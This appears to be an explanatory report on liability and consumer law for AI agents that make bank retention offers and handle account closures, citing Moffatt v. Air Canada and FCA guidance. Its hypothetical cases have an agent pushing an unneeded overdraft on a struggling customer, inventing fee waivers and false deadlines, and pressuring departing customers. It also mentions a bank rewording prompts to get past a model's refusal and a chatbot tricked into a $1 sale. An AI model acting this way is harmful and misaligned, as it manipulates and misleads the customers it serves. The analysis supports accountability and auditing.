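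The Equality Act 2010 covers services in Great Britain, including fee waivers. Suppose a bank makes offers only to customers who open its app every week, because they respond best. If 60% of sighted customers meet that condition but only 20% of blind customers do, the bank has to show that the condition is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Cutting the cost of wasted offers may be a legitimate aim, but saving money alone is a weak justification, and the bank could easily drop the condition. In many cases, though, the Act's exceptions for financial services let firms treat age groups differently.

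EU directives ban direct and indirect discrimination in services on grounds of sex, race or ethnic origin. National laws often add other grounds, so a bank that can lawfully use age as an input in one country can't assume it can do so in another.

US discrimination law covers credit more broadly than deposit accounts. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits creditors from discriminating against applicants on grounds including race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age (Mayer Brown, 2026). The Act covers an overdraft line or a credit card, but not a fee waiver on a checking account. An older civil-rights statute bans intentional race discrimination in any contract. In 2022 the CFPB tried to close the remaining gap by telling its examiners to treat discrimination as an unfair practice, but a federal court in Texas set that policy aside in 2023.

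Even for credit, federal agencies no longer pursue disparate impact. In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B, which implements the Act, to state that the Act contains no "effects test", according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). The change took effect on 21 July. In its supervision, the agency now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The FTC has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

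Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that the courts may interpret the statute differently from the CFPB. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, one group of plaintiffs sued in Washington in May but did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and the written arguments run into December. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and an association of community developers filed a second case in Massachusetts on 29 October. A bank that drops its disparate-impact tests now is relying on both cases failing, and it would have no evidence to offer if a state made inquiries under its own law.

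### Rewarding customers who threaten to leave

Companies have long reserved their best terms for people who complain. In Columbia Business School's *Some customers are best left alone*, Ascarza says that for years companies did nothing until a customer phoned, then agreed to whatever the customer asked for. Suppose a bank has 1,000 customers with the same type of account as Maya, and 100 of them get a three-month waiver by threatening to leave, at a total cost of $3,600. If the bank recovers that from the other 900, each pays $4 more a year.

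The closest UK rule is the Consumer Duty's price and value outcome (PRIN 2A.4), which requires a reasonable relationship between what customers pay for a product and the benefits they get from it. Firms may charge different groups different prices, but they must provide fair value to each group and consider whether vulnerable customers do worse. A bank that waives its fee for anyone who objects isn't automatically in breach. But it must be able to justify charging the full fee of about £12 to customers who never object, which is harder when it readily waives the fee for others.

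The FCA has gone further in home and motor insurance, where since January 2022 it has banned insurers from quoting existing customers more at renewal than equivalent new ones. It had found that six million customers were paying high prices in 2018. No similar ban covers current accounts. EU law and US federal law have no general rule against rewarding people who threaten to leave.

The fairness of the practice depends partly on who asks. In *Search Frictions and Market Power in Negotiated-Price Markets*, Allen, Clark and Houde (2019) estimated that the difficulty of searching for a better deal cost Canadian mortgage borrowers, who negotiate their rates, about 12 Canadian dollars a month. They attributed 28% of that to lenders charging more to people who were less likely to search. Haendler and Heimer, in *The Financial Restitution Gap in Consumer Finance*, found that people from poorer areas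 who complained to the CFPB were less likely to get money back from the company. Retention offers differ from mortgage rates and formal complaints, but both studies suggest that better terms don't go to everyone equally.

AI agents could reduce unequal treatment or make it worse. Asking software to drop a fee takes less nerve than arguing with a clerk, so more people may try. Customers with their own agents could have them threaten to leave every few months. If most customers did that, the bank would have to lower its standard fee or ignore the threats, but customers who didn't know to threaten would have overpaid until then.

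### Maya is short of money

Suppose Maya writes, "Please close my account. They've cut my hours and I can't keep paying for it." The agent infers that she is short of money and replies, "I'm sorry to hear that. I can set up a $500 overdraft to tide you over, so there's no need to close it."

The overdraft doesn't address her problem, which is a $12 fee. She has $900 and hasn't asked to borrow. If she used the whole $500 for six months at an assumed 18% interest, she would pay $45 in interest and another $72 in account fees, while closing the account would cost her nothing.

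This case is clearest in the UK. The Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) 2021 guidance on vulnerability describes vulnerable customers as people whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, and it lists a low ability to withstand financial shocks as one of the main causes. The bank also has to assess whether Maya can afford the overdraft before granting it, and her own message is evidence that she may not be able to. The FCA's *Final non-Handbook Guidance for firms on the Consumer Duty*, which also accepts retention offers, includes an example of good practice in which a lender found that many customers were struggling with late fees, so it waived the fees and made its payment terms more flexible. Maya's bank has learned that she is in similar difficulty and responded by selling her an overdraft, which would probably breach its duty to avoid causing foreseeable harm.

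Since 20 November 2026, the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive has required lenders to tell consumers when automated processing has personalised an offer. Maya's bank would therefore have to include this notice with the overdraft, though it gave none with the fee waiver. It must also assess whether she can repay, and if it automates that assessment, she can ask for a person to be involved. The GDPR is more relevant to the overdraft than to the fee waiver, because lending to someone in financial difficulty resembles the example in the data-protection authorities' guidelines. If Maya had told the bank that she was working less because of chemotherapy, it would generally need her explicit consent to use that health information to choose an offer.

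American law protects her less. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers the overdraft if it is a line of credit, but having less work isn't a protected characteristic. The Act would help her if the bank gave her worse terms because her income came from public assistance. If the bank instead charges a fee each time she overdraws, Regulation E requires it to give her a separate notice and get her consent before charging for cash withdrawals and one-off card payments. She could also argue that the bank took unreasonable advantage of her inability to protect her interests. That argument is fairly strong if the agent implies that she needs the overdraft, but weak if it states the cost and closes the account when she declines.

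The agent can use the same information to help her. It could reply, "I'll close the account. Where should I send your $900? If you'd rather keep an account here, we have one with no monthly fee." The agent doesn't have to guess how poor she is to say this, so a wrong guess can't do any harm. If she mentions debts or missed bills, the agent can also tell her where to get free advice.

### The case for personalised offers

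Some personalisation helps customers. A bank that had to treat all departing customers alike might offer them nothing, because waiving three months' fees for 100,000 of them could cost up to $3.6 million. A personal offer can also fit better, since a frequent traveller may want a card without foreign fees while Maya wants an account without a monthly fee. Targeting can spare people unwanted offers, too. In an e-commerce test, *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (2025) reported that a policy based on uplift contacted only 6.47% of customers yet kept 2.35% more customers, in relative terms, than a policy based on risk scores.

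The main objection is that uplift measures whether an offer keeps customers, not whether it benefits them. Ben may be a persuadable because the waiver makes the account worth keeping, or because he will forget when it ends. A model trained on who stays can't separate these cases. It may even rank forgetful customers higher, since they pay the full fee for longer. For the same reason, it would rarely select the no-fee account for Maya, which would save her $144 a year but leave the bank with only $27.

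A bank can find out which kind of customer it is keeping by checking, a year later, whether the people who accepted its offers paid more than they would have in its cheapest suitable account. If most of them did, the model has been selecting people who don't compare prices. The bank could then exclude offers that leave customers worse off than they would be in that account, and let the model choose among the rest.

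## Who answers for the agent's words, and how a breach is proved

Suppose the agent tells Maya, "Stay with us and you'll pay no monthly fee for twelve months", although the bank's terms allow only three. If a retention clerk had typed that, few people would doubt that the bank was responsible. The bank is very probably responsible for the agent's words too, even though nobody at the bank wrote them, but the reasons are slightly different. The difference matters when a rule depends on what somebody intended or knew.

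### Why the bank answers for the agent

Consumer law places its duties on the firm, even when software writes the message. In the UK, PRIN 2A.6.1R applies the FCA's support rules to every firm responsible for dealing directly with retail customers, "regardless of the channel used". The EU's bans on misleading and aggressive practices bind the trader, and US federal law binds the bank that provides the account.

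The bank cannot shift this responsibility to the agent, because the agent is not a separate legal person. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has confirmed that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. Sheldon Mills's 2026 review for the FCA, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (the Mills Review), notes that some stakeholders still debate the point. In the United States, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of case law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in ways nobody anticipated.

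A UK bank cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the company that supplied the agent, because PRIN 2A.6.1R covers firms that outsource their dealings with customers. In its guidance on the Consumer Duty, the FCA tells firms that they cannot delegate any part of their responsibility to a third party (paragraph 9.40) and that they need systems to check that outsourced support meets the required standard (paragraph 9.41). EU banks remain fully responsible under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to their technology suppliers since January 2025. The three main US banking regulators took the same position in joint guidance in 2023.

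The agent's statements to Maya therefore count as the bank's. American courts reasoned similarly long before language models. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), an insurer's computer reinstated a customer's lapsed policy after he had an accident. A federal appeals court held the insurer to the reinstatement because a computer follows the directions people give it.

A bank may have fewer excuses for software than for staff. An employer can sometimes escape liability for a clerk who acts entirely outside her job, for instance by defrauding a customer for her own gain. An agent that talks to customers only in the bank's chat window never acts outside its job in that sense.

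### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision about a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), from a tribunal in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of their ticket's issue date, but linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied in time. The airline refused a refund, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

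Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" and called the argument "remarkable". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers didn't have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

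The decision has little formal authority. The tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000, according to the law firm Lerners, and Business Law Today notes that the decision did not come from a court. Air Canada also defended itself poorly, and a bank's lawyers would do better. The airline didn't explain why it shouldn't be liable, and it relied on contract terms that it never gave the tribunal.

Air Canada didn't explain how its chatbot worked, so Rivers had no reason to consider whether a model that composes its own sentences should be treated differently. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot*, describes the case as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools, which seems right. The decision is useful mainly because its reasoning is simple and hard to fault.

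A disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes, please check our terms" may not protect a bank that sends customers to an agent to manage their accounts, because the bank can hardly expect them to disbelieve what the agent tells them about a fee. A court would probably still consider a clear warning, since it could make a customer's reliance on the agent less reasonable.

### Whether the bank must honour an invented offer

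Suppose Maya accepts the twelve-month waiver. The bank starts charging her again in the fourth month, and she notices after paying $24. What she can recover depends on the type of claim.

If the agent's promise is part of her contract, the bank owes her all nine months that it wrongly treated as chargeable, worth $108, so it refunds the $24 and waives the other $84. If her claim is for misrepresentation, she is entitled to be put in the position she would have been in without the false statement. She would have closed the account, so she gets back the $24 and can leave, but she can't insist on seven more free months. Rivers used the misrepresentation measure, but he awarded the difference between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare, so in practice the airline had to honour its chatbot's offer.

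UK law gives Maya a good contract claim. Under section 50 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015, anything a trader tells a consumer about a service is part of the contract if the consumer takes it into account in a later decision about the service, such as deciding not to close an account. The section covers statements made "by or on behalf of" the trader, so the bank gains little by arguing that the agent had no authority to promise twelve months.

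In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, lets software form a contract even if nobody reviewed what it did. If the bank argues that Maya gave nothing in return for the waiver, she can answer that she gave up closing her account, which is what the bank wanted.

A customer can't hold a bank to an offer that she knew, or plainly should have known, was a mistake. In 2023 a man persuaded a Californian car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a new Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. The dealer didn't honour the deal, and the man would probably have lost in court. Maya would be in the same position if her agent offered her $9,000 to keep a $900 account open, or if she had tricked it into making the offer. An offer of a year without fees is different, because banks make offers like that.

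### Where the comparison with staff breaks down

Negligence is harder to prove when software makes the mistake. If a clerk carelessly gives a customer the wrong date, the employer is liable for her carelessness however well it trained her. Software can't be careless, so a customer who sues for negligence has to show that the bank took too little care in choosing, instructing or checking the agent. Air Canada offered no evidence of care, which made this easy to show. A bank that tested its agent thoroughly might defeat a negligence claim and still lose under contract law, or under Article 6 of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which doesn't require fault.

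Rules about intent or knowledge create a bigger problem. California's bot law and the EU's ban on false deadlines, for example, both depend on the business's purpose. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over cryptocurrency trades between two automated systems, Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program. That approach works for software that can only follow fixed rules, but works badly when a model produces a false deadline that nobody foresaw.

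Courts have a way around this. In *Meridian* (1995), the Privy Council, which hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, held that whose knowledge counts as a company's depends on the purpose of the rule. For a rule against pressuring customers, the relevant person could be the manager who reads the monitoring reports. If she learned in March that the agent was inventing deadlines but left it running until June, the bank would have known about them from March.

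What a bank knew also affects the penalty. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Act, the maximum civil penalty is $5,000 a day for any violation, $25,000 for a reckless one and $1 million for a knowing one, before adjustment for inflation. This gives a bank an incentive not to review its own chats. But a bank that deliberately avoids reviewing them could be reckless, and in the UK it would also breach its duty to monitor outcomes.

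Some rules bind people and have no equivalent for software. Where the Consumer Duty applies, the FCA's conduct code requires everyone from clerks to executives to work towards good results for customers, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. A clerk who ignores this can lose her job, and the FCA can fine or ban her. If an agent replaces 200 clerks who were each personally bound by the code, responsibility rests with the few people who instruct the agent and the senior managers above them.

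It isn't always obvious which senior manager that is. Addleshaw Goddard reports that UK regulators see no need for a dedicated senior manager for AI, and that in many firms the focus will probably be on the chief of operations, who normally runs the technology. But a marketing or product team may have written the instruction "make three offers first". The bank should record who approved it, because otherwise the chief of operations may have to answer for a sales policy she never saw.

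The FCA's guidance on pay leaves a similar gap. It requires firms to design staff incentives and pay to be consistent with good outcomes for customers. A retention target in an agent's instructions can have the same effect as a bonus, but it isn't a staff incentive. A supervisor would more naturally treat the target as part of the firm's strategy, which must also lead to good outcomes.

In experiments, some models misbehaved without being instructed to, when given only a business reason to refuse a customer. If a bank's model does the same, the bank is still responsible for what Maya was told. The lack of an instruction matters more in deciding the size of a fine and whether a senior manager took reasonable steps.

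### What the FCA has said about autonomous AI

The Mills Review, published on 6 July 2026 and drawing on 140 written submissions, examines this problem in more detail than any other official UK document. It classifies AI systems by the human's role, which ranges from an "operator" who uses AI as a tool, through "collaborator", "consultant" and "approver", to an "observer" who watches while the AI acts within set limits. Maya's agent is at the observer end because no employee approves its replies or the closure.

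Mills found that the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives responsible for parts of a firm, work well while people still make the decisions. At the observer stage, accountability stays clear on paper, but it becomes hard for managers to show that they had meaningful control and for firms to show that customers understood what they agreed to. Firms told the review that they wanted guidance on what counts as "reasonable steps", and none argued for changing the basic model of accountability.

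The Mills Review recommends clarifying the existing rules rather than replacing them. It also calls for firms to keep testing systems after launch and to have controls that detect when a system goes outside its limits. These recommendations are for the FCA's board to consider and are not binding. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expects both regimes to stay as they are, with some clarification for autonomous AI.

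The FCA published its promised examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026) on 19 October and updated the paper on 1 December. The paper concentrates on the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to an analysis by Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The law firm expects supervisors to look more closely at how firms use AI and advises firms to compare their own uses with the examples. The FCA has long held that it won't write AI-specific rules, so the paper helps firms apply their existing duties.

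On 24 November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the regulator is most concerned about agents that go beyond giving information to move money, arrange borrowing or make investments. An agent that closes accounts and sends the balance elsewhere is in that group. The FCA also wants agents to have clear limits, according to *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026).

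### The supplier's part

Even when a bank can't pass its legal duties to a supplier, it can still pass on some of the cost. Technology companies' standard terms usually limit their liability, often to the fees the customer paid over the previous year, and disclaim responsibility for the accuracy of what a model writes. A large bank can negotiate better terms. The most useful ones for Maya's case would give the bank complete logs, notice before the supplier changes the model, the right to test the new version first, and compensation if the supplier's error harms customers. Without notice of changes, an agent that passed every test could behave differently within days.

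In its October paper, the FCA warns of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). Some suppliers may also need FCA authorisation, since calling themselves technology providers doesn't exempt them (Stan, 2026, *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*).

In the United States, a bank's supplier can itself break the federal ban on unfair, deceptive, or abusive practices. The ban covers "service providers", companies that provide a material service to a bank in connection with a consumer financial product. It excludes support services of a kind sold to businesses generally. A company that builds and runs retention agents for banks is probably covered, but one that sells access to a general-purpose model probably isn't. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives a bank substantial help in breaking the ban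 is also liable.

Model developers have published their own rules on what a business may make a model do. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models lets a business restrict what Claude discusses but not turn Claude against its users. Whatever the business instructs, Claude should not manipulate users through false urgency or by exploiting their emotions, deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, or help the business break consumer-protection law at users' expense. It should also tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere. If the bank has told a Claude-based agent never to discuss closures, the agent should therefore at least tell Maya that she has to ask someone else.

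OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's own rules above a business's instructions, and a business's instructions above a user's requests. It forbids the model to steer users by manipulating them psychologically or concealing relevant facts. However, OpenAI wrote that passage about the model's own agendas, and a sales target comes from the bank.

Neither document clearly forbids three polite and truthful offers, and Maya can't enforce either one in court. They describe how the developers want their models to behave, which training achieves imperfectly. The documents may still matter as evidence. If a bank rewrites its instructions several times to get past a model's refusal to invent a deadline, it can't plausibly claim the deadline was an accident. A bank that runs an openly available model on its own computers has no developer watching how it uses the model.

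### What counts as evidence

Most of the evidence is in the bank's hands. The table sets out what each kind can show about Maya's case.

| Evidence | What it can show | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's instructions, with dates and approvals | What the bank intended | Doesn't show what the model actually wrote |
| Full logs, including tool calls and documents the agent retrieved | What the agent told Maya, and why the account stayed open | The bank may not have kept them all |
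| Time from first request to closure | Whether leaving takes longer than joining | Identity checks and pending payments also cause delays |
| Share of customers who start closing an account but don't finish | Whether offers wear people down | Some customers change their minds freely |
| Test customers | How the agent treats identical requests | May not resemble real customers |

Abandonment figures are more convincing if the bank assigns customers at random. Suppose half get three compulsory offers, and the other half get one offer that they can ignore while the closure goes ahead. If 12% of the first group and 4% of the second never finish closing their accounts, the compulsory offers probably caused the eight-percentage-point difference. The bank could then survey the customers who didn't finish to find out how many wanted to stay.

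Complaints alone aren't enough evidence, because in a 2022 survey cited in the FCA's guidance, 18.6% of bank and building society customers who had a problem didn't report it. A firm's board must review at least once a year whether customers are getting good outcomes, and the FCA can ask for the resulting report and the data behind it. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026) covers a review in which the FCA accepts fewer indicators from small firms if they can show how they find and address harm. A bank that handles 100,000 closure requests a year is too large to use that allowance.

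Maya needs less proof. Moffatt's most important evidence was a screenshot. In the EU and the UK, she can also ask the bank for her personal data, including the chat, and the bank normally has one month to provide it. If the bank can't produce the log, it may lose the argument. When Air Canada didn't submit evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, Rivers inferred that it wouldn't have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure.

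Regulators can test an agent by posing as customers. EU law lets national consumer authorities make test purchases under a cover identity, and the FCA uses mystery shoppers. One test of a scripted chatbot showed what every customer would see, but an agent built on a language model can answer each customer differently, so a single test that finds no breach proves very little.

### How many chats to read

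Suppose 1% of closure chats break a rule. The chance that *n* randomly chosen transcripts contain no breach is then 0.99ⁿ. An auditor who wants a 95% chance of finding at least one breach needs 0.99ⁿ to be at most 0.05, so *n* must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99, or about 298.1. She therefore has to read 299 transcripts, which takes about 25 hours at five minutes each, a workload any bank can manage.

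If a reviewer finds no breaches in a random sample of about 300 transcripts, she can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. A bank that handles 100,000 closure requests a year could still have nearly 1,000 breaches a year. To rule out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence, she would need 2,995 transcripts with no breaches.

The calculation holds only if she recognises every breach she reads. If she notices only 80% of them, she needs 373 transcripts. The sample must also be drawn from all chats in which a customer asked to leave, including those the agent filed as complaints or as "customer retained". A sample of completed closures would leave out the people the offers wore down.

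Random samples often miss problems that affect small groups. If 2% of closure chats mention a death, a random sample of 299 transcripts will include only about six of those chats, and an agent that pressures bereaved customers could easily go unnoticed. The auditor should draw a separate sample of 299 from the chats that mention a death.

Finding one breach is also much easier than measuring how common breaches are. If three of the 299 transcripts contain one, the best estimate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2.9%, or 200 to 2,900 customers a year. Under EU law, one wrong answer to one customer can be enough to count as a misleading statement. A US regulator arguing that a practice causes substantial injury would want a better estimate. Software can provide one by scanning all 100,000 chats, as long as people check its judgements against a random sample they have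 read themselves.

### How well agents follow written policies

Public tests give a rough idea of how often an agent departs from its instructions. *τ-bench*, which the software company Sierra released in 2024, gives an agent a written service policy, tools and a simulated customer, and checks whether it leaves the records in the correct state. It also measures whether the agent succeeds every time it repeats a task. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on one attempt, but fewer than 25% on all eight attempts. The second figure matters to a bank because it has to treat every customer equally well.

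Scores on the follow-up, *τ²-Bench*, are far higher. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 completed 98.7% of the telecoms tasks and 82.0% of the retail ones. Two months later, Anthropic reported 99.3% and 91.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Yet GPT-5.2 completed only about a quarter of the tasks in *τ-Knowledge*, the version set in an imaginary bank, where it had to search for the relevant rules instead of being given a single policy. Newer models would probably do better, but the gap suggests that a bank can reduce errors by giving its agent a short, complete closure policy instead of making it search for the rules.

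These tests measure whether an agent obeys the business, not whether it obeys the law. An agent that makes Maya sit through all three offers, as instructed, would get full marks. A more obedient model makes a good policy safer and a bad one more harmful. It also makes the bank's instructions better evidence of what customers experienced.

### Who can act, and what they can order

In the United States, the CFPB can order refunds and penalties, but it is much weaker than it was. In April 2025 its leadership told staff to halve the number of supervisory examinations, and in July Congress cut the cap on its funding from 12% of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses to 6.5%. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation can still enforce the FTC Act's ban on unfair or deceptive practices against the banks they supervise.

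State attorneys general can enforce the Consumer Financial Protection Act against state-chartered banks. Against national banks, they can enforce only the regulations the CFPB has issued under the Act, and none of those covers retention offers. They can use their own states' consumer laws instead. Since February 2026, New York's law has covered unfair and abusive practices as well as deceptive ones. Maya can't sue under the federal ban herself. She could sue for breach of contract or under state law, but many account agreements require private arbitration and bar class actions, and few people would go through arbitration over $24.

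British customers have a much easier route. Maya complains to the bank and then, if she is still unhappy, to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for her. It decides what is fair and reasonable, and its decision binds the bank if she accepts it. It can order a refund, compensation for distress and the closure of the account. The ombudsman usually charges the firm several hundred pounds per case, so a sensible bank refunds a disputed £12 fee straight away. The service has told the FCA that more consumers are using AI in their complaints, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FOS response to FCA on the long-term impact of AI* (2026). Banks may therefore receive many more complaints about small sums.

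Customers can't sue for a breach of the Consumer Duty, but the FCA can fine a bank, restrict its business or require it to repay everyone affected. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking general consumer law. In its guidance, the FCA also expects a firm that discovers a recurring fault to consider repaying customers without waiting for complaints. The bank can usually identify those customers from the same logs that prove the fault.

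In the EU, national authorities can fine a bank and order it to stop a practice. For breaches that affect consumers in several countries, the maximum fine under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive must be at least 4% of turnover in those countries. Customers harmed by an unfair practice can claim compensation or, where relevant, a price reduction or an end to the contract. Approved consumer organisations can bring a claim on behalf of a group, which is practical when each customer has lost only €12. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, cover software but not purely financial losses, so Maya can't claim under them.

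No court or regulator is publicly known to have ruled on an AI agent's retention offers or its handling of an account closure. The Financial Ombudsman Service publishes thousands of decisions a year, however, and one of them could involve such an agent without anyone having noticed. Test cases are unlikely because the losses are small and a bank can end almost any individual dispute by refunding a few fees. The first important case is more likely to come from a regulator, a consumer organisation or a former employee with a copy of the bank's instructions to the agent than from an individual customer.
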